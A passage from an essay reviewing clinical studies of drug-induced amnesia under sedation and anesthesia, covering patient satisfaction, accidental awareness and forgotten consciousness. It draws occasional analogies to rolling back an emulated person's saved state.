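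AFibber had hoped "to absorb all the goings-on" until it was time to go under, and was surprised and a little disappointed. If the patient had known more about midazolam, they would probably have asked to go straight to propofol and fentanyl. In the friendly post, AFibber praises the smooth anesthetic and says the result was excellent. This is only one person's story, and someone who writes to a medical forum about an anesthetic record is probably more curious than most patients.

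The same patient, AFibber, objected to losing the interesting minutes but did not want to remember the removal of the breathing tube or the gagging that might come with it. It seems natural to want to remember some parts of a procedure and not others, but general surveys miss this because they treat the whole procedure as one event to be remembered or forgotten.

Without the records, AFibber might never have known anything was missing. Other patients who would have liked to remember may not know they have forgotten anything, and they would not show up in a survey as dissatisfied.

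Some people also have colonoscopies without sedation, and some like to watch the screen. Their choice shows that patients can want to stay awake for a procedure that others would gladly forget. It is weaker evidence that they value the memory, since a person may refuse a sedative to drive home or avoid its risks. To find out, a doctor would have to offer them a drug that left them alert and able to drive but erased their memory of the procedure, and see how many accepted.

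### Nobody asks how patients feel about the gap

Researchers do not appear to have surveyed patients directly about whether the memory gap itself upset them. The standard questionnaires would not reveal this. Researchers who look for awareness during anesthesia commonly use a short interview called the modified Brice questionnaire, and *The relationship between different bispectral index and the occurrence of dreams* gives one version. The interviewer asks patients for the last thing they remember before going to sleep, the first thing they remember after waking, and anything they recall in between. The interviewer also asks patients who dreamed whether the dream was pleasant, indifferent or unpleasant, but does not ask patients who recall nothing how they feel about that.

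*Protocol for the BAG-RECALL clinical trial*, from a large trial of ways to prevent awareness, includes a much longer follow-up interview. The interviewer asks, "Do these memories trouble you?" and then asks about fear, anger, flashbacks and bad dreams. But only patients who have reported memories of their surgery receive this interview. That makes sense for a trial about awareness, but it means that patients who remember nothing are not asked whether the gap troubles them.

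We are left with what patients mention without prompting, and they rarely mention the gap in their memory. They do bring up thirst, needles and sore arms, so this is some evidence that few find the gap very upsetting. It is poor evidence about milder feelings, such as AFibber's disappointment.

Except for Rowley and colleagues', the surveys above rarely separate being unaware from being aware and forgetting, so a respondent who says she wants to "know nothing about it" could be asking for either. A better survey would have people rate four versions of the same fifteen-minute procedure. In the first, the patient is unconscious. In the second, she is awake and comfortable, and remembers it. In the third, she is awake and comfortable but forgets it. In the fourth, she is awake and in pain, and forgets it. People who rate the third below the second object to losing the memory, even when nothing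 bad happened. People who rate the fourth below the third care about pain that they will not remember.

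## Clinical trials and cohorts: are patients who forget more satisfied?

Many clinical studies record both how much patients remember and how satisfied they are. In some of them, patients who forget are more satisfied than patients who remember, as we would expect if amnesia makes people more satisfied. But patients who forget have usually had deeper sedation, and perhaps less pain, which may explain the difference instead.

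### A thousand dental patients

The best evidence that patients who forget more are more satisfied comes from a Tokyo study of 1,000 people having dental treatment under sedation, *Optimal and safe standard doses of midazolam and propofol* (Masuda, Nonaka and colleagues, 2017). About half of them had a dental phobia. An anesthesiologist gave each patient a milligram of midazolam every minute until their speech slurred or their eyelids drooped, then kept them sedated with a propofol drip. Once they were fit to go home, patients rated their comfort as good, fair, poor or bad, and said whether they remembered none, a little, most or all of the treatment. The researchers counted only "good" as satisfied.

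Of the 393 patients who remembered nothing, 349 (89%) were satisfied, compared with 363 (60%) of the 607 who remembered at least a little. Having no memory of the treatment was the strongest predictor of satisfaction in the study (odds ratio 5.07, 95% confidence interval 3.53 to 7.29).

The odds of an outcome are the number of people who have it divided by the number who don't. Among patients with no memory, 349 were satisfied and 44 were not, so the odds were about 7.9 to 1. Among the rest, the odds were 363 to 244, or about 1.5 to 1. Dividing 7.9 by 1.5 gives an odds ratio of about 5.3. The published figure is a little lower because it adjusts for drug doses and how well each patient cooperated. The bottom of the interval, 3.53, is far above 1, the value that would mean no connection, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Patients who forgot were about one and a half times as likely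 to be satisfied (89% against 60%), not five times as likely, because an odds ratio compares odds rather than percentages.

Nobody assigned these patients to forget, so something else could have caused both the amnesia and the good ratings. Staff gave 213 patients extra sedation, two thirds of them because they complained, and these patients were less satisfied. Someone who complains halfway through an extraction is having a bad experience and is probably alert enough to remember it. The bad experience explains the poor rating, and the memory may only be a sign of that experience.

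Patients who forgot were probably also more deeply sedated. The dentists reported that patients who later remembered nothing were somewhat harder to work on, which suggests deeper sedation because heavily sedated people tend to cooperate less. Adjusting for dose does not correct for this difference, since the same dose can leave one patient chatting and another barely responsive.

Satisfaction peaked at 3 milligrams of midazolam and fell at higher doses. Masuda and colleagues suggest this is because patients feel bad when they lose control of themselves. If so, some patients on high doses must have remembered enough of the experience to be bothered by it.

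A small pilot study, *Procedural sedation and recall in the emergency department*, found a similar pattern when it scored patients' recall, pain and satisfaction from 0 to 10. Patients who recalled more were less satisfied, with a correlation of −0.785, where −1 would mean that satisfaction fell with every increase in recall. They also reported more pain (a correlation of 0.683). More deeply sedated patients recalled less, especially on midazolam. Because sedation, recall and pain all varied with satisfaction, the correlations alone can't show which of them made patients content.

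### Patients who remember and are just as satisfied

A randomized trial can separate some of these causes. In *Safety profile of sedative endoscopy including cognitive performance in liver cirrhosis*, Yoo, Goong and colleagues (2019) studied 60 people with advanced liver scarring who needed a camera examination of the gullet and stomach. They randomly assigned 20 patients to midazolam, 20 to propofol and 20 to both. The table gives the patients' average scores out of 10.

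| | Midazolam | Propofol | Both drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the endoscopy | 2.6 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| Waking during it | 2.6 | 7.0 | 1.4 |
| Recalled pain or discomfort | 0.9 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Overall satisfaction | 8.8 | 8.4 | 8.8 |

Patients on propofol woke more and remembered far more than the others, but they were only slightly less satisfied, and the difference was not statistically significant. Propofol may have caused so little amnesia here because the doses were small (typically about 50 milligrams in total) and the drug wears off fast.

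The trial was too small to show that memory makes no difference. Satisfaction varied by about two points between patients, so with 20 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a true difference of a point or more. The propofol group also had little pain to remember. At most, the trial suggests that remembering a fairly comfortable endoscopy does not bother people much.

The Belgian dental surgery study, *A comparative study of patient satisfaction about anesthesia with dexmedetomidine*, had a much larger difference in memory between groups. Patients chose between general anesthesia and dexmedetomidine, which staff sprayed into the nose and topped up with small doses of propofol and fentanyl. In the dexmedetomidine group, 17% had complete amnesia for the operation, compared with 98% under general anesthesia. Half of the dexmedetomidine group remembered painless sensations, and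 13% remembered pain. Only one of them reported fear or stress during the operation.

The patients who remembered more were slightly more satisfied, giving the anesthesia department an average of 3.84 out of 4, compared with 3.75 from patients who had general anesthesia. The difference is statistically significant but tiny, and it may be partly due to sore throats and thirst, which were more common after general anesthesia. Patients who dreaded being awake could also ask for general anesthesia, which complicates the comparison. Still, the study shows that people who are willing to stay awake can remember dental surgery, sometimes including pain, and be very satisfied.

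When dexmedetomidine patients named the worst part of the anesthetic, the most common answer was fear (27%), as it was after general anesthesia. Only one of these patients reported fear during the operation, so most of this fear probably came beforehand, and amnesia for the operation would not have erased it.

Direct comparisons of dexmedetomidine with midazolam are also evidence against amnesia as the main source of satisfaction. The review *Dexmedetomidine versus Midazolam in Procedural Sedation* found eight studies, with a total of 597 patients, that measured patient satisfaction. Satisfaction was higher with dexmedetomidine in four studies and not significantly different in the other four. Midazolam is the better-established amnesic, so if forgetting were what patients liked most, satisfaction should have been higher with midazolam in at least one study. But dexmedetomidine also relieves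 some pain, which midazolam does not, and that could have outweighed any benefit of forgetting.

Patients seem to be more satisfied with midazolam than with a placebo. *Midazolam for sedation before procedures in adults and children* (Conway, Chang and colleagues, 2021) pooled two trials with 123 adults and found that the proportion of satisfied patients was 21% higher on midazolam. The review found no clear difference in anxiety or recall, either of which might have explained the higher satisfaction, but the evidence was very limited. The estimate for anxiety was compatible with anything from a large reduction to almost a doubling, and the estimate for recall came from one study of 23 people. Of the seven trials that compared injected midazolam with a placebo, only that one reported how many patients remembered the procedure.

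### A sedative before general anesthesia

Much larger trials have tested premedication, a calming drug that patients take shortly before a general anesthetic. Maurice-Szamburski, Auquier and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Sedative Premedication on Patient Experience After General Anesthesia*, randomly assigned 1,062 adults at French teaching hospitals to lorazepam (a longer-acting benzodiazepine), a placebo, or no premedication. A day after surgery, patients filled in the EVAN-G questionnaire, which scores satisfaction from 0 to 100.

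According to an NHS summary of the trial, the average scores were 72 with lorazepam, 71 with the placebo and 73 with nothing, and the differences were not statistically significant. Lorazepam did slow recovery. In *Pre-anaesthesia sedation may do more harm than good* (2015), The Pharmaceutical Journal reports that doctors could remove the breathing tube after 17 minutes in the lorazepam group and 12 minutes in the group that took nothing. Forty minutes after surgery, 51% of the lorazepam group had recovered their mental abilities, compared with 71% of the group that took nothing.

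*Preoperative Midazolam and Patient-Centered Outcomes of Older Patients* (Kowark, Keszei and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar trial at nine German hospitals. The analysis covered 607 patients aged 65 to 80, who swallowed either 3.75 milligrams of midazolam or a placebo 30 to 45 minutes before surgery. Average satisfaction on the same questionnaire was 69.5 with midazolam and 69.6 with the placebo.

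The midazolam probably did calm people, since only 27% of the patients who took it arrived in the operating room with a systolic blood pressure (the higher number) above 160, compared with 46% of the placebo group. It also increased amnesia, which 27.9% of the midazolam group and 18.7% of the placebo group reported the next day. Neither effect raised the overall satisfaction score. Even the most anxious patients were not clearly more satisfied with midazolam, although the trial had excluded anyone who specifically asked for a calming drug.

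These results are only weak evidence against the claim that amnesia makes patients content. Everyone in both trials had a general anesthetic, so nearly all of them would have forgotten the operation anyway. The premedication could only make them forget the time around it as well, such as the wait and the ride to the operating room.

In the German trial, midazolam also increased the share of patients with amnesia by only nine percentage points. If forgetting the wait raised a patient's satisfaction score by 10 points, a large effect on this questionnaire, the average for the midazolam group would rise by less than one point. The trial can't rule out a rise that small, because its 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.9 points lower with midazolam to 1.6 points higher. The trials are a good reason not to give premedication routinely, but amnesia could still matter a good deal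 to the patients who have it.

The French trial offers slight evidence of this. Kowark and colleagues note that patients on lorazepam gave better scores than others for pain, discomfort and waiting, even though their overall scores were no higher. Patients would most like to forget those parts of the day. But lorazepam might also have made them easier to bear at the time, and the German trial found no such pattern with midazolam.

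Kowark and colleagues also recorded whether patients found their amnesia unpleasant, which the surveys in the previous section did not. Four patients in each group reported an unpleasant feeling. (The paper prints this as 13%, but four out of 304 is 1.3%.) Since 140 patients in the two groups reported amnesia, at most about 6% of them disliked it.

This is probably the most direct evidence in any of these trials that people don't mind a drug-induced gap in memory. But these patients knew they were about to be unconscious for an hour or more, and the midazolam took away only a little extra time that most of them had spent waiting, which few people would miss. Losing the memory of a conversation or an hour of work could feel different.

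### What staff saw and what patients recalled

Emergency departments are a good place to compare what patients go through with what they say later, because doctors there straighten broken bones and push dislocated joints back into place. NEJM Clinician, which summarizes research for doctors, describes an Australian study of 125 patients given various sedatives for such procedures. Doctors and nurses watched for grimaces and groans, nurses questioned the patients once they had recovered, and researchers telephoned 110 of them three days after the procedure.

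Staff noted grimacing or groaning in 49% of patients. Fewer than one in ten recalled the procedure when asked straight afterwards or by telephone. So even if everyone who recalled it had grimaced or groaned, about four in five of the patients who showed these signs of pain had no memory of it.

More recent results with remimazolam are much the same. In *Remimazolam for procedural sedation in the emergency department*, Andreassen, Nielsen and colleagues (2025) followed 103 patients in Aalborg, Denmark, most of whom needed a joint put back or a fracture straightened. Staff saw a pain response, such as waking up, moaning or grimacing, in 41% of them. Ten minutes after waking, all but two patients said they remembered no pain. Between 90% and 96% had amnesia for the procedure (the paper's figures disagree). The few who remembered it were all satisfied with their sedation.

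The staff were satisfied too, judging all 103 sedations a "success for all of the involved," although six of the procedures failed and two in five patients had shown signs of pain. The staff member who asked each patient how satisfied she was had also given her the drug, so she may not have wanted to complain.

A deeply sedated person can grimace by reflex, so a grimace does not prove that the patient felt pain. Waking up and moaning is stronger evidence. At least some of the Danish patients were probably in pain for a minute or two and content ten minutes later because they had forgotten it. Satisfaction scores don't measure whether forgotten pain still matters, which is a moral question.

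We can learn even less about amnesia from a high satisfaction score when almost everyone forgets. In *Efficacy and safety of remimazolam besilate for sedation in outpatients*, Oue, Oda and colleagues (2023) gave remimazolam to 29 people having wisdom teeth removed. Twenty-six remembered nothing, and 26 were satisfied or very satisfied. The three who remembered anything are far too few for a comparison. In *High-flow nasal cannula oxygenation reduces desaturation risk during diagnostic flexible bronchoscopy*, a trial with 330 patients, nobody recalled having a camera passed into the lungs under deep sedation, and more than 97% would have had it again the same way. They may have been glad to forget, or they may have been unconscious and never suffered.

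### Why ratings follow remembered pain

In the 1990s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the physician Donald Redelmeier had colonoscopy patients rate their pain repeatedly during the procedure, then asked them afterwards how bad the whole thing had been. The later judgments depended mostly on the worst moment and the last few minutes, and very little on how long the procedure had lasted.

In a later randomized trial with Joel Katz, they tried to use this to improve patients' memories of the procedure. For half of the patients, the doctor left the tip of the colonoscope resting in place for a short time before taking it out, which made the procedure longer but the ending milder. These patients remembered the colonoscopy as less unpleasant than the others did, even though the extra time had only added discomfort.

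So a patient's rating can differ from what she went through even when her memory works normally, and amnesia can widen the difference. Suppose the woman having a colonoscopy under midazolam felt pain of 7 out of 10 at the bend in her bowel and 2 out of 10 at the end. If she remembered everything and averaged the worst moment and the ending, she would rate her pain at 4.5. If she remembered only the ending, she would probably say 2. If she remembered nothing of the procedure, she would have no pain to report and would have to judge the visit by the consent talk, the needle and the recovery room.

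Amnesia could also make her rate the procedure worse than it deserved. If the drug wore off just before a painful ending, she would remember the worst part and none of the comfortable half hour before it.

On this account, amnesia should raise satisfaction when a procedure hurts and make little difference when it doesn't. The studies roughly fit this prediction. Patients who forgot were more satisfied in the Tokyo cohort, where some people complained during treatment, and in the emergency department pilot, where those who remembered more also reported more pain. Memory made little or no difference in the endoscopy trial, where patients recalled hardly any discomfort, or in the Belgian study, where most recalled no pain. But these studies also differed in their drugs, procedures and questionnaires, so the fit could be a coincidence. A proper test would measure pain during the procedure and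 check whether amnesia raises satisfaction only among patients who were in pain.

Amnesic drugs may not make every procedure equally acceptable, however. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Safety and efficacy of remimazolam compared with midazolam during bronchoscopy*, randomly assigned 100 patients to one of the two drugs, without any opioid painkiller, for a camera examination of the airways. Of the 79 patients who had no biopsy, 66 (84%) were willing to have the examination again, compared with 14 of the 21 who had one (67%; counts calculated from the reported percentages). With so few patients, the difference could be chance. If it is real, some patients may have remembered the biopsy, or been put off by a sore chest or worry about the result, which the drugs would not have erased.

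### Contentment with care, not with the gap

The EVAN-G questionnaire has 26 questions in six areas: attention from staff, information, privacy, pain, discomfort and waiting. Memory is not one of them. A patient could hate having lost part of her day and still score highly if the staff were kind, her pain was controlled and she did not wait long. AFibber, the heart patient who regretted the lost minutes, would count as satisfied on nearly any such questionnaire.

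Questions about comfort have a different problem, because a patient who remembers nothing of her treatment doesn't know how comfortable she was. When Masuda and colleagues asked, such a patient may have answered "good" because nothing bad came to mind, or because she felt fine by then. Some of the difference between 89% and 60% may therefore come from patients rating a period they could not recall. They would look more satisfied even if they had been as uncomfortable as everyone else and had no feelings about the missing memories.

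Most patients also give high scores whatever happens, which makes differences hard to find. The average was 8.6 out of 10 in the endoscopy trial and above 3.7 out of 4 in both Belgian groups. Mild regret about forgetting half an hour would hardly change these scores.

A satisfaction score would be even less informative after a rollback. The restored person could rate only the consent talk and how people treated her when she came back, so her ratings would be the same whether the erased hour had been delightful or miserable. To learn what the hour was like for her, an operator would have to ask before restoring the saved state.

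## Patients who remember, and patients who were aware and forgot

Occasionally, a patient becomes conscious under general anesthesia and can describe it afterwards, which anesthetists call accidental awareness. Many more patients seem to become conscious and then forget. Those who remember are often badly upset, while those who forget hardly ever complain. This is weaker evidence that forgetting keeps people calm than it seems, because the two groups also differ in other ways.

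### Waking up during an operation

A twelve-year-old girl called Sandra woke up in the middle of an orthodontic operation and could not move. She heard the surgeons chatting. She tried to move her eyes, then her toes, then every other part of her body, while she wondered whether she was about to die. At last she managed to move one arm, and she punched the surgeon in the face. Afterwards she repeated to the staff what she had heard them say, but they told her she had imagined it. For about fifteen years she had nightmares in which a monster leapt on her and paralyzed her.

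Sandra tells her story near the start of the Royal College of Anaesthetists' *Accidental Awareness during General Anaesthesia in the United Kingdom and Ireland* (2014), the report of the Fifth National Audit Project, or NAP5. It is the largest study of the subject. For a year, coordinators in every public hospital in the two countries sent in all new reports of awareness from patients, however long ago the operation had been. One patient reported awareness 62 years after the operation. A panel that included anesthetists, psychologists and a lay member reviewed 300 reports in full, and judged 141 to be certain, probable or possible cases of awareness under general anesthesia. With six more cases from intensive care, and about 2.8 million anesthetics given a year, that is roughly one report for every 19,000 anesthetics.

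Researchers who interview every patient after surgery, often several times over a month, find about one or two cases in every 1,000 anesthetics. That is far more than NAP5 found, because it counted only patients who came forward. Some patients may say nothing because the memory seems trivial, like one man who told an interviewer that he had been aware but did not think it worth discussing. Others may find it too painful to talk about. According to Wang, Deeprose and colleagues in *Psychology in the operating theatre* (2013), memories of surgery can also be faint at first and become noticeable only later, so repeated interviews catch some that patients would not have reported without being asked.

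If the interview figures are right, patients can't be staying silent only because what they remember was trivial. In the interview studies that the Royal College of Anaesthetists cites, about a third of the patients who remembered something reported pain or distress. At one case in 600 anesthetics, that is one distressed patient in 1,800. About half of the patients in NAP5 had been distressed, or one in roughly 37,000. On these figures, about 19 out of 20 distressed patients never reported what had happened. The calculation is rough, partly because some of the interview studies covered patients at unusually high risk, but it is a reason not to treat silence as contentment. Patients also rarely complain about gaps in their memory, and some of them may be bothered by the gaps without saying so.

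Three quarters of the episodes in NAP5 lasted less than five minutes, according to a companion paper, *5th National Audit Project (NAP5) on accidental awareness during general anaesthesia* (2014). Even so, 51% of patients felt distress (95% confidence interval 43% to 60%) and 41% suffered longer-term harm (33% to 50%). The harm included anxiety, poor sleep, flashbacks and, in a minority of patients, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Almost half of the patients described their memories neutrally, as a few isolated details. *Bridging neural circuits and clinical outcomes*, a review from 2026, describes awareness with recall as an uncommon complication that can still lead to PTSD.

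### Paralysis, and not knowing what is happening

For many operations, anesthetists give a drug that paralyzes the patient's muscles to help the surgeon reach otherwise inaccessible parts of the body. The drug does not relieve pain or make the patient unconscious. Anesthetists in the UK used it in 46% of general anesthetics, but 93% of the patients who reported awareness had received it. Patients reported awareness after about one in 8,200 anesthetics with the drug and one in 136,000 without it.

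Part of the explanation is that a paralyzed patient who starts to wake up can't move, so the anesthetist doesn't see the movement that would otherwise prompt them to give more anesthetic. Wang, Deeprose and colleagues say there is abundant evidence that anesthetists would not notice such a patient waking from changes in heart rate, sweating or tears, though most anesthetists believe they would.

Paralysis also seems to make the experience itself worse. According to the Royal College of Anaesthetists' patient leaflet, *Accidental awareness during general anaesthesia*, one in five people who report awareness felt pain, and half were distressed. So even if every patient in pain was distressed, most of the distressed patients felt no pain. Pandit (2025) argues in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* that being unable to move was worse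 than pain. Patients knew what pain was, but the paralysis was new to them, and some felt entombed.

Pandit, who led NAP5, has a theory about why. When the lower parts of the brain start a movement, they also send the cortex a copy of the instruction, called an efference copy, which the cortex compares with what the body then feels. If the movement goes as expected, the cortex can ignore it. If nothing moves, the mismatch rouses the cortex, which sends stronger commands that also fail. In a lightly anesthetized patient, the paralysis could therefore help cause both the waking and the panic.

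Pandit admits that critics could call this a "theory of convenience," fitted to the observations afterwards, and that it does not yet make a testable prediction. He also goes too far in writing that only paralyzed patients suffered psychological trauma after awareness. NAP5 counted 11 cases in which the patient had not received a paralyzing drug, too few to show that awareness without paralysis never causes trauma. The college's leaflet says more cautiously that most cases with longer-term distress involved a paralyzing drug.

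Patients who don't understand why they can't move may conclude that they are dying. *Consent in the context of AAGA*, Torevell, Plaat and colleagues' chapter of the NAP5 report, describes a patient who was mistakenly given the paralyzing drug before the anesthetic. Staff noticed promptly and gave propofol, but by then the patient had struggled to breathe, felt dread, and thought this was a fatal reaction to the anesthetic. Over the following weeks, the patient became anxious and tearful, slept badly, and developed symptoms consistent with PTSD.

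Staff had warned this patient about accidental awareness before the operation, but the warning evidently did not help the patient recognize what was happening. Torevell and colleagues conclude that a warning alone did not seem to reduce the psychological harm, although they found a record of such a discussion in only three cases. A patient told that she might wake up may still not know that a drug can leave her unable to breathe for herself, that a machine will breathe for her, and that the paralysis will pass.

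Explanations during or soon after the episode may help more. According to the Royal College of Anaesthetists, patients whom staff reassured early often did well, while those who were disbelieved or treated unsympathetically tended to have lasting harm. Sandra's nightmare stopped when she finally connected it with having been paralyzed on the operating table. In the 1970s, an anesthetist named Tunstall kept a woman largely awake but paralyzed throughout her surgery and communicated with her through movements of one hand. Pandit presumes that the reassurance and her ability to move protected her from trauma, but he adds that doctors would not now consider keeping a patient awake this way wise or even ethical.

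None of this evidence comes from an experiment. Patients who were already coping well may have been easier to reassure, and staff may have been quicker to deny the worst mistakes. Still, the pattern makes sense, because someone who knows that the paralysis is temporary has less to fear than someone who thinks she is dying, even if both remember every minute.

### Remembering sedation

Thirty-two of the reports to NAP5 came from patients who had received only sedation, as their doctors had planned. The doctors considered it normal to remember some of the procedure, but the patients thought something had gone wrong. Reports of awareness were about as common after sedation by anesthetists (one in 15,500) as after general anesthesia.

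One young patient had an endoscopy with a throat spray and 4 milligrams of midazolam. According to the hospital's leaflet, this was not a general anesthetic, patients would be able to hear and follow instructions, and some stayed alert while others remembered little. The patient signed the consent form and confirmed understanding the sedation guidelines. Afterwards the patient was in tears, called the whole procedure "very distressing," and told a nurse that staff had promised sleep. The sedation record listed the patient as awake, with no or minimal discomfort.

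Torevell and colleagues cite a study of this misunderstanding by Esaki and Mashour (2009), who interviewed 117 patients after sedation or regional anesthesia, which numbs part of the body. Patients had most often expected "complete unconsciousness." The person providing the anesthesia had told only 58% of them specifically what to expect. Some of the rest had presumably agreed to sedation or regional anesthesia thinking they would be unconscious.

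The Anesthesia Awareness Registry, a voluntary American register, collects reports from patients who remember procedures under general anesthesia or sedation. Kent, Mashour and colleagues (2013) used it to study the psychological effects of unexpected memories. Of the patients who reported awareness under sedation, 78% were distressed and 40% had long-term psychological effects, including PTSD, according to SBS's *Awake on the table*. These patients were distressed even though sedation does not normally involve a paralyzing drug. But people are more likely to report an experience that upset them, so the figures can't show how common distress is among people who remember sedation. By contrast, many of the Belgian dental patients who remembered their surgery were very satisfied.

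The journalist Kate Johnson, who wrote the SBS article, remembered waking three times under sedation. During a finger operation, she heard someone hammering a metal rod into her joint and felt only curiosity. While doctors were fitting her pacemaker, she opened her eyes to find a cloth over her face, felt a fluttering in her chest, and sobbed. She told the surgeon she was not in pain, and the fear soon passed. Neither of these awakenings seemed strange to her because staff had told her she would not be entirely asleep.

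The third time, she woke during a gastroscopy, a camera examination of the gullet and stomach. She gagged on the tube, tried to pull it out, and heard someone yell, "Hold her arms!" She had received midazolam and expected to forget, but she remembered the panic. She had flashbacks and nightmares and was diagnosed with acute stress disorder, a short-lived condition similar to PTSD.

Johnson remembered all three procedures, but only the third caused her lasting distress, because of the choking and the struggle. Her experience suggests that remembering a procedure is not enough to cause such distress. If the midazolam had worked, she might have gone home content, like the tearful teenagers in Manchester who remembered none of their dental treatment. In the article, she wonders whether she would have had the nightmares anyway, without knowing why.

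Doctors sometimes insert a breathing tube while a patient is awake. Most of the patients interviewed for *Awake intubation creates feelings of being in a vulnerable situation* called this an acceptable experience and said they would not hesitate to have it again. They remembered feeling the tube go down, but it went quickly, and they fell asleep as soon as it was in place. One woman compared it to childbirth, which she called nasty and painful but something a person forgets once she is well. For one older man, the worst part was remembering nothing between going to the hospital and being home again.

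### Asking a paralyzed patient to squeeze a hand

All the evidence so far about waking up during surgery comes from patients who remembered it. To find patients who were conscious and forgot, researchers have to ask them at the time, but a paralyzed patient cannot answer. The isolated forearm technique, which Tunstall introduced in the 1970s, gives these patients a way to respond.

Before giving the paralyzing drug, the anesthetist inflates a cuff around one of the patient's upper arms, tightly enough to stop blood from flowing into the forearm. The anesthetist then injects the drug into the other arm, and it paralyzes the rest of the body but cannot reach that forearm. After the drug has cleared from the blood, the anesthetist can release the cuff and the hand can still move. Somebody then tells the patient to squeeze the hand. If she does, they may ask her to squeeze again if she is in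 pain.

A patient who follows the instruction seems to have connected consciousness, meaning she is aware of her surroundings, whether or not she will remember them. *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017), by Sanders and colleagues, reports how often this happened among 260 adults at six hospitals. The researchers gave the instruction just after an anesthetist had put in the breathing tube, which is a strong stimulus. Twelve patients (4.6%) responded, and five of them signaled that they were in pain. The researchers questioned 253 of the 260 patients after surgery, and none remembered anything from the operation.

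Patients who responded were younger on average (39, compared with 51 for the rest), so a later study looked only at younger adults. *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults* (Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues, 2022) tested 338 people aged 18 to 40, and 37 (11%) responded. Women responded about twice as often as men (13% against 6%). Medical Brief reported that about half of the 37 indicated they were in pain. Nobody remembered the commands, according to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022), but one participant could clearly recall the experience of surgery, according to Scimex's article of the same title.

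In these studies, 46 to 110 of every 1,000 patients responded, whereas only one or two in every 1,000 remember being aware when interviewed. The patients and anesthetics differed, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most people who become conscious under anesthesia forget it. Wang, Deeprose and colleagues also describe older work in which 44% of patients on a once common anesthetic responded sensibly to commands at some point, and almost all of them remembered nothing of the surgery.

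Some hand movements may not have been answers. Lennertz and colleagues also played nonsense statements to their patients, to check whether they were responding to the meaning of the command. Thirteen people responded to the command but not to the nonsense, and four did the reverse, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. The other 20 presumably moved both times. They may have been conscious but confused, or the sound alone may have made them move. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, a 2026 review, also cautions that responses from some patients do not establish that connected consciousness is common among unresponsive anesthetized patients in general.

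These patients had a free hand and hardly ever used it to attract attention, which is another reason to doubt that they were awake in the way Sandra was. According to Pandit, patients tested with this technique move when told to but do not start signaling by themselves, even during surgery. Sandra searched her whole body for something she could move, and she hit the surgeon as soon as she could. A patient who squeezes only on request may be in a dimmer state, with less fear and less of a plan to escape. If so, her experience differs from Sandra's in more than the missing memory.

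### Can forgotten awareness cause symptoms later?

Forgetting an operation might not protect a patient from its effects, because laboratory tests suggest some implicit memories can form under anesthesia. Wang, Deeprose and colleagues describe patients who developed psychological problems after seemingly uneventful surgery that they did not remember. Investigators who checked the anesthetic records often found signs that the anesthesia had been too light.

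These cases are hard to interpret because the investigators started with patients who already had symptoms. People develop anxiety and sleep problems after surgery for many reasons, including pain, bad news and the illness itself. If investigators examined the records of patients who recovered well, they might find light anesthesia just as often. The case reports are a reason to look for an effect, but we can't use them to establish whether it happens or how often.

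The best-known early experiment is even weaker evidence. In 1965, the psychiatrist Bernard Levinson staged a crisis during the operations of ten deeply anesthetized dental patients, saying aloud that the patient's lips were too blue and that he would give more oxygen. When he hypnotized them a month later, four repeated his words exactly and another four recalled something of the operation. But Levinson knew what had been said when he hypnotized them, so he could have led them to the right words without meaning to. Even if the memories were real, the experiment did not show that they had made anyone ill.

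Experts disagree about how seriously to take the possibility. The psychologist Jackie Andrade told Johnson that bad experiences during surgery could plausibly reduce patients' well-being afterwards, "but it is hard to prove." The anesthetist Andrew Davidson called the evidence for implicit memory "very mixed" and thought that claiming long-lasting effects was a big leap. Aeyal Raz, an anesthesiologist who was then running a study of awareness and later symptoms, said that most of the few patients who remembered something had symptoms related to PTSD after 30 days, mainly trouble sleeping. Many more had responded during surgery but forgotten it, and he thought it was too early to say whether they were at higher risk.

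The forearm studies seem to offer some reassurance, though their patients had protections that an ordinary patient who wakes up paralyzed does not. Pandit writes that patients tested with the technique do not show later anxiety, even if they remember the commands. This is perhaps the most relevant recent claim about what happens to people who were aware and forgot. But he also points out that these patients had consented to the test, and researchers generally told them beforehand to expect commands. They could also move a hand, and an anesthetist would normally respond to a squeeze by giving more anesthetic.

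To settle whether forgotten awareness harms patients, researchers would need to follow large numbers of responders and similar nonresponders for months, with interviewers who did not know which patients had responded. If 5% of patients respond, a study of 1,000 people would include only about 50 responders. If PTSD affected 4% of responders and 2% of the rest, two of the 50 would have it instead of one, a difference that could easily be chance. Forgotten awareness does not obviously cause severe symptoms in most people, but a smaller effect, or serious harm to a few people, could have gone unnoticed.

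### Memory is not the only difference

The table compares four groups of patients who were conscious for at least part of a procedure.

| | Remembered it | Paralyzed | Knew they might be conscious | Lasting distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental awareness in NAP5 | Yes | Usually | Rarely | About 4 in 10 |
| Recall of sedation, in the registry | Yes | Not usually | Often not | 4 in 10, among people who chose to report |
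| Awake intubation | Mostly | No | Yes | Most would have it again |
| Response to a hand command | Almost never | Except for one hand | Told to expect commands | None, according to Pandit |

No two groups in the table differ only in memory. Pain also differed, affecting about one in five of the patients who reported awareness to NAP5 and roughly half of those who responded to hand commands. The second group may have been less upset afterwards because they forgot, but they were also better prepared, able to answer, and possibly less conscious to begin with.

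The evidence lacks a comparison with ordinary patients who wake up paralyzed, frightened and unprepared, and then forget. If they were calm afterwards, that would be much better evidence that amnesia protects people. But doctors do not know who these patients are, because without a cuff they cannot signal during the operation, and afterwards they have nothing to report.

The evidence about expectations is somewhat better, because three of the groups in the table mostly remembered what happened. Patients who knew they would be awake for a breathing tube usually coped well, while many who expected to be unconscious did not. These groups are hard to compare, because their procedures were different and the registry attracts people who were upset. But together with the NAP5 patients who did better after an early explanation, the comparison suggests that people can tolerate remembering something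 unpleasant if they understood what was going on.

During the hour before an agreed rollback, an emulated person would know what was coming, so she would be closer to the patients who expected the breathing tube than to Sandra. But if the rollback failed, the emulated person would be more like Johnson after the gastroscopy. She might have accepted a frightening hour only because the operator had told her she would not remember it.

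## Drug-induced gaps that do cause distress, and what sets them apart

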